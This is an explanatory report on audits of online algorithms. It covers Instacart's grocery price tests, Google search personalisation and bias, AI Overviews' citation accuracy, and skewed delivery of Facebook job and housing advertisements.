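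In 2016 the same three researchers published an audit of Amazon's marketplace, covering every merchant that sold any of 1,641 best-selling products over four months. They looked for sellers whose prices closely tracked another price, such as the lowest rival offer, which is a sign that software sets them. More than 500 sellers fitted the pattern. The two audits offered a way to work out from outside how changing prices were set. Neither was designed to test whether a company based prices on personal traits.

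### Five grocery baskets on Instacart

Instacart is one of the largest grocery delivery and pickup platforms in the United States. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments for retailers. Instacart advertised that the software could raise a shop's sales by 1% to 3%, and assured retailers that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment".

In September 2025 Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank and advocacy group, tested Instacart's prices with Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news outlet. They ran one test for each of five stores: a Safeway in Seattle, two Safeways in Washington, D.C., a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and a Target in North Canton, Ohio. In four of the tests, volunteers joined an hour-long video call, and researchers helped them put the same 18 to 20 products in their carts.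 At the end of the call, everyone took screenshots of the prices without buying anything. The fifth group did the same in a conference room about a mile from the store.

The researchers analysed results from 193 of the 437 people who sent in prices. Different shoppers saw different prices for 74% of the products, with as many as five prices for a single product. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. For the products with more than one price, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average.

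At the Saint Paul store, nearly every shopper belonged to one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every product. About a quarter of shoppers saw the lowest total, $81.24, and 5% saw the highest, $86.78. Shoppers with a lower total could still see higher prices for some products, and one with the cheapest cart saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

Some shoppers saw different discounts on the same final price. At one Washington Safeway, a bottle of ketchup was $4.99 for everyone, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some shoppers and $5.59 for others, so the apparent saving was either 30 or 60 cents.

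Everyone shopped at the same time, so changes over time probably don't explain these gaps. The researchers did not run twin accounts, but a server with an out-of-date price is unlikely to have produced five prices for the same eggs, or whole baskets that matched to the cent within each group.

### Where the $1,200 comes from

The best-known figure from the study is that Instacart's pricing could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. It starts from Instacart's own estimate that groceries cost $363 per person per month:

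$363 × 4 people × 12 months = $17,424 a year

$17,424 × 0.07 ≈ $1,220

The 7% is the gap between the cheapest basket and the most expensive. In the totals Groundwork Collaborative published, the most expensive basket cost 8.4% more than the cheapest in Seattle, 7.2% more in North Canton, 6.8% more in Saint Paul and 4.5% more at each of the two Washington, D.C., stores. So $1,200 is the yearly difference between a family that is always in the most expensive group and one that is always in the cheapest. The study's summary fairly calls this a "cost swing", but elsewhere the study wrongly describes it as the extra amount a household exposed to average fluctuations would spend.

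In North Canton, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, 21% saw $87.91 and 13% saw $90.47. The average total was about $86, or 2% above the lowest. A 2% difference adds up to roughly $350 over a year.

Even that figure uses the cheapest basket as the baseline. Instacart said that most customers see the "standard price", while some see slightly more and others slightly less. For a box of crackers in Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price, $4.89, and 8% saw the lowest, $3.99. If $4.89 was the standard price, the other shoppers got a discount. Estimating overcharging requires knowing what each product would have cost without the test, which the study could not observe.

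The tests may also cost shoppers money in a way this kind of audit cannot detect. A retailer that learns from a test that people will pay $4.89 for crackers can end the test and charge everyone $4.89, so two shoppers who compared their screens would find no difference.

### Random tests or personal prices

The investigators also checked whether average prices differed by shoppers' age, race, gender, income or how often they used Instacart, first one trait at a time and then together in regression models. The differences were small and not statistically significant. Shoppers in the conference room got much the same results as those who joined from around the country, which suggests that location did not matter either.

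These results fit Instacart's account that it assigned customers to price groups at random. The study found price tests but did not find prices based on personal traits, though it did not rule them out. The investigators did not collect shopping history in the Safeway tests, so the finding on past use of Instacart rests on the two Target stores. There, they asked how often people had used Instacart but not what they had bought, which would be far more useful to a company trying to guess what someone will pay.

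The sample was also too small to detect minor effects. In North Canton, the standard deviation of the basket totals was about 2.5%. If the other stores were similar and the 193 shoppers split into two equal groups, such as men and women, the standard error of the difference between their average baskets would be

2.5% × √(1/96 + 1/97) ≈ 0.36%.

The study would then often miss a gap of less than about 0.7%, or $120 a year. A better test would have given the same person several new accounts, much as Hannak's team repeatedly cleared one browser's cookies. If Instacart assigned prices at random, that person's accounts would land in different groups.

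The volunteers were mostly members of Consumer Reports and followers of More Perfect Union who could manage a video call, a shopping app and screenshots at once. This selection hardly weakens the finding that prices differed, since two shoppers are enough to show that. It matters more for the comparison of shoppers' traits, because people with poor digital skills, who may also be older or poorer, were largely missing.

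The investigators discarded 244 submissions, or 56%. Some volunteers would not create an account, and others left products out of their screenshots or chose the wrong size or shop. Dropping these submissions was right, because an 18-ounce box of cereal entered as an 8.9-ounce one would have created a false price gap. But the exclusions left an average of only 39 shoppers per test, and may again have disproportionately removed less experienced users.

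The 74% figure covers only baskets that the investigators chose at five shops, so it cannot be generalized to everything sold on Instacart. In November 2025, the investigators had 88 volunteers check two products at 15 retailers and found signs of similar tests at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts Farmers Market. Instacart said only ten of its retail partners ran tests.

### Instacart's reply and the end of the tests

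Instacart told the investigators that the tests were short and random, used no personal or demographic data, and resembled those that retailers have long run in physical shops. It added that food brands advertising on the platform may use data on customers' behaviour to decide on discounts. It also said that retailers "set and control their prices on Instacart". But Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices and added a charge for its own costs, and that it had been testing how large that charge should be.

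The investigators published their findings on 9 December 2025. Within two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or the FTC, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Reuters had also reported that the FTC was investigating. On 22 December Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately. It conceded that they had "missed the mark for some customers" but denied that they were surveillance pricing. It said that families shopping at the same store at the same time would now see the same prices.

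The promise covers prices but not discounts. Instacart told Consumer Reports that retailers and food brands could go on testing promotions on its customers. On 8 January 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked Instacart for its agreements with 14 retailers and brands, and complained that it had hidden its pricing disclosures in fine print. In a case unrelated to the price tests, Instacart agreed in December 2025 to refund $60 million to customers over its subscription practices.

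### Laws and inquiries up to December 2026

New York began requiring shops to disclose personalised prices a month before the Instacart study appeared, and bans followed in 2026. The table draws on Greenberg Traurig for the state measures and on Kim (2026), *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, for New York City's.

| Place | Status | What the measure does |
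|---|---|---|
| New York State | In force since 10 November 2025 | Requires a notice when an algorithm sets a price from a customer's personal data |
| Maryland | In force since 1 October 2026 | Stops large food shops and food delivery services from using personal data to charge a customer more for untaxed food |
| Connecticut | Starts on 1 July 2027 | Bans most pricing from personal data by retailers and delivery services |
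| New Jersey | Starts on 1 August 2027 | Bans the use of personal data to vary the price of groceries, including household goods |
| New York State (One Fair Price Act) | Legislature passed it on 4 June 2026; not signed as of 2 September | Would ban most pricing from personal data, for all kinds of goods and services |
| New York City | Council passed it on 12 November 2026 | Bans surveillance pricing online and in shops, with fines of up to $1,000 per transaction |

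All these measures concern personal data, which the Instacart study did not find to be affecting prices. If Instacart's account is right, most of them would probably not have stopped its tests. This is arguable, because a company has to recognise a customer's account or device to keep them in the same price group. Godoy (2026), in *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*, describes the One Fair Price Act as covering data traceable to a person "or their device". The bill would also cover reference prices, which is relevant to Instacart's varying "original" prices. Price steering appears to fall outside these bans, since a shop can change the ranking of products without changing any prices.

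Discounts are the main point of dispute. Uber, whose delivery service lets restaurants offer discounts based on a customer's earlier orders, argued that New York City's ban would make it harder for small restaurants to find customers. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, replied that the ban would not affect discounts. *Limits on Surveillance Pricing*, an analysis by another law firm, Steptoe, gives the economic case for discounts: a coupon for someone who has not bought a product in months may prompt a purchase they would not otherwise have made, which benefits both buyer and seller.

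But an exception for discounts can undo a ban. A shop that wants to charge one customer $6 and another $5 can set the price at $6 for everyone and send the second customer a $1 coupon. New York's state bill tries to prevent this by requiring that discounts follow uniform rules and by limiting the data used to set them.

The FTC's position has shifted. In July 2024 it ordered eight companies involved in pricing technology to explain how they used customers' data. It reported in January 2025 that such companies could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements, and that those it examined had worked with at least 250 clients. Groundwork Collaborative says the Trump administration then shelved the inquiry. In August 2026 the agency proposed a policy under which a business that hides its use of personal data in pricing may be breaking the law (Hong, 2026, *FTC moves to make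 retailers disclose use of 'personalized pricing'*). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it cannot ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. By October, when the delivery company DoorDash agreed to buy Instacart for about $17 billion, the FTC was opening an investigation into surveillance pricing, according to Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up*.

### Why price audits are rare

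Prices account for only a small share of published audits despite the political interest in them, partly because price audits take so much work. Search auditors can concentrate on Google, but an audit of one shop, such as Sears, covers only that shop. Every shop also lays out its pages differently, so researchers have to write a separate program to find the price on each. Mikians and colleagues noted that this does not scale as the number of retailers grows.

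Realistic customers are also hard to obtain. Hannak's team could build purchase histories on travel sites but not at general retailers, where they would have had to buy goods and send them back. The Instacart study recruited real people instead of creating fake histories, but lost more than half of their submissions.

Null results may also have discouraged researchers. An audit of 25 airlines' websites, cited by Hannak and colleagues, found no price discrimination, despite years of complaints from travellers. Audits of this kind mostly record the price on the page, and Hannak's team explicitly left out coupons. Personal data may well influence coupons more than listed prices, particularly now that several laws restrict its use in setting listed prices but allow it for coupons.

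Price audits from 2026 are hard to find. In February, Gardner and Gedye (2026) presented the Instacart study to a United Nations working group in *Same Cart Different Price*, but the tests dated from September 2025. Kim reports that in November the New York City Council cited an investigation in which Target's app priced a television at $499 or $599, depending on whether the shopper was inside the store or in its car park. This is good evidence that the price depended on location, but it does not show why. The app may have been switching between Target's online price and the store's own price rather than estimating what that shopper would pay.

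## Search audits and what Google shows to whom

Search is the most audited kind of system, and most of the audits concern Google. They examine whether people get different results for the same query, whether the results lean politically, and how they portray groups of people. The first question became prominent in 2011, when the activist Eli Pariser warned of a "filter bubble" in which an algorithm shows people only what it predicts they will want. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) recounts his best-known example. During the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests, while others got links to travel agencies.

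### Do different people get different results?

Hannák and colleagues ran their tests in 2012 and 2013 and first published them in a 2013 conference paper. They paid 200 Google users $2 each to run 80 searches in their own browsers. To measure the noise, the researchers' server repeated each search twice from fresh accounts with almost no history. Results differed between a real user and a fresh account 11.7 percentage points more often than they did between fresh accounts.

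Most of this personalisation was based on location. Searches for chains such as Gap and Home Depot were among the most personalised, and Google showed users branches in different places even though all the searches came from one IP address. The first result on the page varied least.

To find the causes, the team built sock puppets that differed in one feature and ran 120 queries a day for 30 days. They compared the pages as they later did with shops, using the Jaccard index for overlap and Kendall's τ for order. Ten shared results form 45 pairs, so

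τ = (C − D) / 45,

where C is the number of pairs in the same order on both pages and D is the number in reversed order. Swapping two neighbouring results reverses one pair and lowers τ from 1 to about 0.96. In one check, browsers with identical settings had an average Jaccard index of 0.998 and a τ of 0.88. They saw almost exactly the same links, but with the equivalent of two or three neighbouring pairs swapped.

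Only two features had a measurable effect on Google's results. Being logged in changed the order of the links, and location changed which links appeared. The Jaccard index between results for accounts in different US states averaged 0.91. Replacing one link on a ten-link page gives an index of 9/11, or 0.82, so 0.91 amounts to about one replaced link on every second page. Browser, age, gender, search history and browsing history made no difference beyond the noise.

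One experiment tested for a filter bubble using ten accounts that each favoured one news site, such as Fox News. They ran 24 news searches a day and clicked on that site whenever it appeared. After 30 days, the favoured site ranked about where it did for an account that never clicked on anything.

Google did use very recent searches to choose results. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothes shop "urban outfitters" also saw results about its shops in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the researchers waited 11 minutes between queries.

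These results are strong evidence that Google in 2012 and 2013 was not showing people largely different results based on their past clicks, but they do not rule out every form of such personalization. A month of automated clicking creates much less history than years of real use, and all the queries were in English and aimed at Americans. The team also counted different links without checking whether they led to different information.

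### Do results lean politically?

A search engine could show everyone the same page and still favour one party. In *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) looked for both personalisation and partisan bias. Soon after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, they recruited 187 people to complete a survey and install a browser extension that collected their search results. The extension ran political queries in a normal window and in a private one, which does not use the person's account or cookies.

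The researchers scored each website by who shared it. They had a large panel of Twitter accounts that they could match to US voter registrations. If r is the share of the panel's Republicans who linked to a site and d is the share of its Democrats, the score is

s = (r − d) / (r + d).

The scale runs from −1, for a site that only Democrats shared, to 1, for a site that only Republicans shared. If 3% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats shared a site, it scores 0.5. *The New York Times* scores −0.26, Fox News 0.61 and Breitbart 0.74. A score of zero means equal proportions of each party shared the site, not that its content is neutral. People also share articles to denounce them, and every article on a site gets the same score.

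Since readers pay most attention to the top of the page, the researchers also weighted the scores by rank. They took the score of the first result, then the average of the first two, then of the first three, and so on down the page, and averaged all these averages:

B(r) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_r) / r

B^w = [B(1) + B(2) + … + B(n)] / n

Suppose a page has three results that score 0.6, 0 and −0.3. The plain average is 0.1. The running averages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the weighted score is their mean, 0.33. In reverse order, the same three results have a weighted score of −0.12. On a page of ten results, the first carries 29% of the weight and the tenth carries 1%.

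Robertson and colleagues found little evidence of a filter bubble. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so the weighted averages were to the right of the unweighted ones. This comparison isolates the effect of Google's ordering of the links, but cannot show whether Google chose a fair set of links. In Northeastern University's *Before Trump's angry tweet, he should have searched Google for Northeastern's research*, Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, summed up the comparison between Democrats and Republicans: "We're all seeing the same stuff." That is slightly too strong, because a companion paper, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson's *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results* (2018), found that personalisation varied significantly with the type of query, the participant's characteristics and the date.

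An auditor needs a standard of fairness to judge which links Google shows. In *Seek and you shall find*, The Economist built a model that predicted how many links each news site should get, based partly on ratings of its trustworthiness. Left-wing sites did not appear more often than predicted. Results for some queries did differ from the prediction. *The New York Times* was over-represented for "Trump", and Fox News got far more links than expected for "crime". The magazine acknowledged that its model would be partisan if the fact-checkers and prize juries it relied on were partisan.

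Scores for whole websites also don't cover the text on the results page. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets*, compared the short extracts under Google's links with the pages they came from. They found that the extracts generally used more partisan language than the pages, for both left-leaning and right-leaning queries.

Location might still have affected search results about local politics. In *Searching for Elected Officials*, Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched for members of the US House of Representatives from every congressional district, each day from September to December 2020. They collected 20.1 million pages and found that a few mainstream sources dominated the results. This concentration may deserve as much scrutiny as personalisation, because it gives a few sites great influence over what people read about their representatives.

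### What people saw and what they clicked

Most search audits use queries written by the researchers, but partisans may type different ones. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) therefore recorded volunteers' own searches around the US elections of 2018 and 2020. Their browser extension saved 105,327 result pages from 276 people in the first wave and 227,659 pages from 459 people in the second. They counted a result as followed if the person visited it within a minute of seeing it. *Nature* published the study in 2023.

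The table gives the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat, on the same scale from −1 to 1.

| News sources | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited anywhere on the web | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in what people saw is roughly the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the gap in what they visited is the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. Differences in age, other demographics and query wording largely explained the small gap in exposure. The second row gives the fairest comparison with the first, because the third includes sites that people reached without using Google. That comparison still supports the researchers' conclusion that users' choices mattered more than Google's ranking.

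The volunteers agreed to let researchers watch their browsing, and 63% of those in the 2018 wave were strong partisans, whom the study had deliberately over-sampled. The data came only from desktop computers. In 2018, about 2% of the average participant's result pages contained at least one source that the researchers classed as unreliable, so a small gap between parties doesn't mean that the results were good.

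### How are groups portrayed?

In 2011 the communication scholar Safiya Noble searched Google for "black girls", and the first result was a pornographic site. Her 2018 book, *Algorithms of Oppression*, used this and similar searches to argue that commercial search engines reproduce racism and sexism. Noble studied ordinary search results, whereas Latanya Sweeney had found arrest-record advertisements beside searches for names. One page is enough to prove that Google returned such results, so Noble did not need a large sample or a noise baseline. Her method could not determine how many people saw the results or what caused the ranking. Google later changed the results for "black girls".

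Judging image results for occupations requires a precise definition of fair results, which Noble's example did not need because few people would defend that page. In 2015 Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson compared the share of women in Google's image results for 45 occupations with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Women made up 11% of the people pictured for "CEO" but 27% of American chief executives. For "telemarketer" the figures were 64% and 50%. Overall, the images slightly exaggerated existing gender stereotypes and slightly under-represented women.

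The size of the gap depends on the benchmark. Women's share of the images of chief executives was 16 percentage points below their share of the actual job and 39 points below an equal split. If an occupation and its images are both 90% female, the gap is zero measured against the workforce but 40 points measured against an equal split.

The case for matching image results to the workforce is that pictures affect what people believe. In an experiment by Kay and colleagues, changing the share of women in a set of image results shifted viewers' estimates of how many women did the job. Results that match the workforce should therefore mislead people least. But the workforce is partly a product of past discrimination, and a girl who searches for "engineer" may be wondering what she could become. Showing equal numbers of men and women would serve her better, though it could lead other viewers to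 overestimate women's progress in the profession.

Neither benchmark shows what the ranking algorithm contributed. If only 11% of the suitable photographs of chief executives on the web show women, Google's results reflect the supply of pictures. If the figure is 25%, the ranking makes the imbalance worse. An auditor needs this comparison to blame the algorithm, but it is hard to make because nobody outside Google can see its full index. National statistics are also a poor fit for a query that names no country. The workforce is the best default for judging whether image results give an accurate picture of a profession today, but whether a search engine should aim for accuracy or encouragement is a question of values.

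### Autocomplete

Google's suggestions influence a search before any results appear. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, took legal action because Google suggested "escort" and "prostitution" after her name. News of the case led more people to search for and click on those words, which reinforced the suggestions.

Google offers at most ten search suggestions at a time, too few to reveal subtler patterns. Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, collected more by entering the names of 55 German politicians, adding each letter of the alphabet in turn, and then using the suggestions as new queries, to a depth of eight steps. They collected 21,407 suggestions over two days in February 2022, discarded branches that no longer concerned the politician, and sorted the rest into politics, places and personal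 matters.

Women's names drew somewhat more political suggestions than men's names and fewer suggestions of places. Haak and Schaer detected no difference in personal suggestions, such as those about spouses or hairdressers. The political difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and they tested several traits against several outcomes, so it could easily be due to chance.

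### Ranked results tested by participants

Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, asked users what they thought was wrong with ranked results. In late 2025 they held three workshops in Glasgow with 21 participants, who searched a copy of Wikipedia using two ranking methods. One mostly matched keywords, and the other used a neural network to judge meaning. For the query "famous doctor", the keyword method scored 0.09 and the neural method scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure of whether relevant results come first.

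Participants raised concerns that such a measure does not capture, including who gets represented and what the document collection contains. But they also became less critical of the neural method because it seemed so competent, and they missed some of the manipulation that the researchers had planted in the rankings. The study used only 21 volunteers and a custom search engine, so it cannot show how often this happens on Google. It does show a risk in relying on users to find faults in systems that usually work well.

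### Answers written by AI

Google's AI Overviews are summaries with citations that its Gemini model writes and that appear above the ordinary links. Google reports that more than two billion people see them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries from a location in Virginia between 13 March and 21 April 2026, using a blank browser each time. An overview appeared for 13.7% of the queries. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions, 26.6% for health queries and 7.5% for politics queries.

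Such rates depend heavily on the queries. About half of Xu and colleagues' queries were about sport. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) used a different set and got Google overviews for about 97% of queries in both Chinese and English. Hardly any of the cited websites were the same in the two languages (the Jaccard index was 0.034). If 100 sites had been cited in each language, about seven would have appeared in both.

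Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the cited pages. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

The true rate is probably below 11%. The researchers could not read cited posts and videos on social platforms, and if these supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between the overview and the check. However, this method would not detect false claims that match their sources.

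Whether overviews use better sources than ordinary search also depends on the benchmark. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, while all the links on the first page of results averaged 0.61. But half of the first-page links led to platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, often far down the page. The top three links averaged 0.75, slightly above the 0.74 for overviews on the same queries. This comparison is more useful because people click mostly on the top links.

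Health audits have also tested consistency, medical safeguards and accuracy. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. When an overview appeared on the same page as a featured snippet (an extract that Google highlights from one website), the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. Only 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets included medical safeguards. In Xu and colleagues' data, cited pages supported 95% of health claims, though from only 74 overviews. Both findings can be true, because an overview and a snippet can each accurately reflect a different website and still disagree. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tests accuracy more directly by grading health overviews against criteria that physicians wrote.

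Overviews also complicate the earlier finding that users' choices matter more than Google's ranking. In 2018 and 2020, people mostly had to pick a link to get an answer. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. When a reader stops at the overview, researchers have no click to study, and Google has chosen the answer's sources. Xu and colleagues used blank browsers, so they could not test whether those answers differ from one person to another.

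## Who is shown a job or housing advertisement

An employer who advertises on Facebook chooses who may see the advertisement, and Facebook then chooses which of them do. Journalists and regulators at first focused on the employer's choice. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) showed that Facebook's choice can skew the audience by sex and race even when the advertiser targets everyone.

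### How an advertisement reaches a person

Advertisers supply text and a picture, set a budget and define an audience. They can select people by age, place or interests, or upload a list of names and phone numbers that the platform matches to accounts. These settings can exclude people. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica bought housing advertisements on Facebook that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities".

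Whenever a person's page has a free slot, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers whose audience includes that person. Advertisers usually set only an overall budget and let the platform bid for them. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook ranks advertisements by their "total value":

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that someone will do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

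Suppose a warehouse bids $2 per click for a job advertisement without asking Facebook to favor men or women, and ignore the quality score. If Facebook predicts that 1% of men and 0.5% of women will click, the advertisement is worth 2 cents for a male viewer and 1 cent for a female viewer. If a rival advertisement is worth 1.5 cents for any viewer, the job advertisement reaches only men. Now suppose the prediction is 1% for everyone, but a cosmetics company will pay 2.5 cents to reach a woman. The job advertisement again reaches only men, this time because women cost more to reach.

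### Sweeney's 2,184 names

Latanya Sweeney of Harvard University searched for her own name and saw an advertisement asking whether she had been arrested. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records, but its database held no arrest record for her. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) reports her subsequent searches for 2,184 full names of real people on Google and on the Reuters news site, where Google also placed advertisements. The first names came from earlier research on race and naming, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment.

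On Reuters, 60% of Instant Checkmate's advertisements for Black-associated first names contained the word "arrest", against 48% for white-associated names. On Google, 92% of its advertisements for Black-associated names suggested an arrest, against 80% for white-associated names. Both gaps were statistically significant, but Sweeney could not tell from the searches who caused them. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same wording for groups of surnames, whatever the first name. If so, the gap arose after Google received the advertisements. Google's system may have favoured the wording that people clicked on most for each name, but Sweeney could not see the clicks or the bids.

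### Identical targeting, different pictures

Ali and colleagues avoided part of this problem by buying the advertisements themselves and comparing how Facebook delivered them. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements and knew the exact targeting and budget of each one. Later researchers call this method "paired ads", and it fits the category that Urman and colleagues named repurposing.

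Facebook told the researchers how many men and women each advertisement reached, but not the audience's race. To infer it, they used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race and address. They uploaded a list of 400,000 white voters from around Wilmington and Raleigh and 400,000 Black voters from around Charlotte, Greensboro and other cities. Facebook also reported where viewers were, so the researchers could count a viewer in Raleigh as white and one in Charlotte as Black. They excluded the roughly 10% of deliveries outside these areas. A second list swapped the regions, with Black voters from Raleigh and white voters from Charlotte. Using both lists separates racial differences from regional ones, such as a greater interest in cheap houses around Wilmington.

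An advertisement's budget alone changed who saw it. When the researchers ran the same advertisement with daily limits from $1 to $50, men made up more than 55% of the audience at very low budgets and less than 45% at high ones. In later tests they therefore gave every advertisement the same budget. They also ran the advertisements they were comparing at the same time and targeted them at the same audience, so that each competed with the same advertisers for the same people online.

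With all this held equal, an advertisement for bodybuilding reached an audience over 75% male, and one for cosmetics reached an audience over 90% female. The researchers then removed the text and pictures and added them back one at a time. With only a web link and a blank image, the audiences were 48% and 40% male, respectively. Adding a headline or text changed little, while adding the picture produced most of the skew.

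Facebook was almost certainly classifying images by machine and using the result to choose the audience. Two experiments count against an alternative explanation, that men clicked on the bodybuilding picture early on and Facebook responded by finding more men. In one, the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, and within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked. In the other, they made pictures 98% transparent, so that the file still contained the image data but viewers saw only a white square and could not react to the picture. Among all US users, the audience was about 60% men for invisible pictures of stereotypically male interests and about 45% men for invisible pictures of stereotypically female ones, much like the visible versions.

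The researchers next advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. The evidence is stronger on sex than on race, because the job advertisements ran on only one arrangement of the regions. Greater demand for taxi work around Charlotte could therefore look like a racial difference.

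The housing advertisements ran on both arrangements. Those for luxury rentals reached an audience estimated to be 27% white, compared with 49% for cheap houses to buy. An unrelated advertisement that linked to Google also reached an audience that was about 72% Black, even though the uploaded lists were half Black and half white. The Black and white people on the lists may have differed in how many had accounts or were online. The 22-point gap between the two housing advertisements is therefore better evidence of skew than either one's distance from 50%.

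Ali and colleagues tested only their own advertisements, so they could not say how Facebook delivers lumber or housing advertisements in general. They also did not call every skew in delivery discrimination. One of their advertisements, for country music, reached mostly white users, and few people would object to that.

### The price of reaching women

The effect of budget fits an explanation that Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, had proposed for why men saw an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) more often than women did. They ran the same Facebook advertisement in 191 countries, targeting all adults, with an initial maximum bid of 20 cents per click. Men saw it about 28% more often than women, and the gap was widest between the ages of 25 and 54. Smaller campaigns in the United States on three other platforms also reached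 more men than women.

| Platform | Times shown to women | Times shown to men | Women's click rate | Men's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.98 million | 2.53 million | 0.167% | 0.131% |
| Google's display network | 26,817 | 38,000 | 1.71% | 0.97% |
| Instagram | 1,560 | 9,595 | 0.27% | 0.59% |
| Twitter | 52,363 | 66,243 | Not reported | Not reported |

Lambrecht and Tucker considered several explanations for the Facebook result. Women who saw the advertisement clicked more often than men, so a low response from women did not seem to explain the gap. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men. The gap was no larger in countries where women had less schooling or took less part in the labour market, which counts against the idea that the system had picked up local prejudice.

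The remaining explanation was price. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women, with the clearest difference among those aged 35 to 44. In data from an online retailer, women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to go on to buy, which may explain the higher bids. At these prices, an advertiser with a low bid would lose more of the auctions for women. The STEM campaign paid almost exactly the same per click for both sexes, about 12 cents, but that average covers only the auctions it won.

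Lambrecht and Tucker call this explanation "suggestive rather than conclusive". Their evidence on clicks is weaker than it looks, because it covers only people to whom Facebook chose to show the advertisement. If Facebook predicted that most women would ignore it and showed it only to those most likely to click, the women who saw it would click often even if women in general would not. The later experiments with transparent pictures show that Facebook could make such a prediction before anyone had clicked. Price and prediction may both have contributed, and a test with one advertisement cannot separate their effects.

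In *STEM and teens*, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019) found a similar result among younger users. They ran 101 simultaneous campaigns, each aimed at one high school, and girls received on average 24 fewer impressions than boys. An impression is one showing of an advertisement, so the same person can account for several.

An advertiser could correct the imbalance by running separate campaigns for women and men. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, but Facebook rejected the advertisement. Its rules against job discrimination forbade targeting one sex, even when the purpose was to make sure that women were included.

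### Two similar jobs

A platform could defend a skewed job advertisement by arguing that more men than women are qualified for the job. US employment law forbids advertising that prefers one sex or race, but allows a preference based on a genuine occupational qualification. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this defence by comparing advertisements for two jobs that needed similar qualifications, at employers whose workforces had different proportions of women. If Facebook were matching people to jobs by qualification, the two audiences should have had about the same proportion of women.

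| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50%) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) |

The sales figures describe whole industries, and the Domino's figure comes from a British pay report, but the advertisements ran in North Carolina. These mismatches matter little because the test requires only a difference in the expected direction.

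In February 2021 the researchers ran each pair at the same time and to the same audience on both Facebook and LinkedIn, and repeated this with three audiences. They used neutral pictures, such as company logos. LinkedIn does not report viewers' sex, so they adapted the regional method, uploading men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half. To compare the share of women who saw each advertisement, they calculated

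z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of viewers and s is the share of women among all viewers together. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. If each advertisement had 1,000 viewers, 55% of them women for one and 50% for the other, z would be 2.24.

On Facebook, all nine comparisons were statistically significant, and in each one the ad for the employer with more women reached a larger share of women. The z-score was at least 11 in all the sales job comparisons. Qualifications poorly explain this difference, since the same people were about equally able to deliver pizza and groceries.

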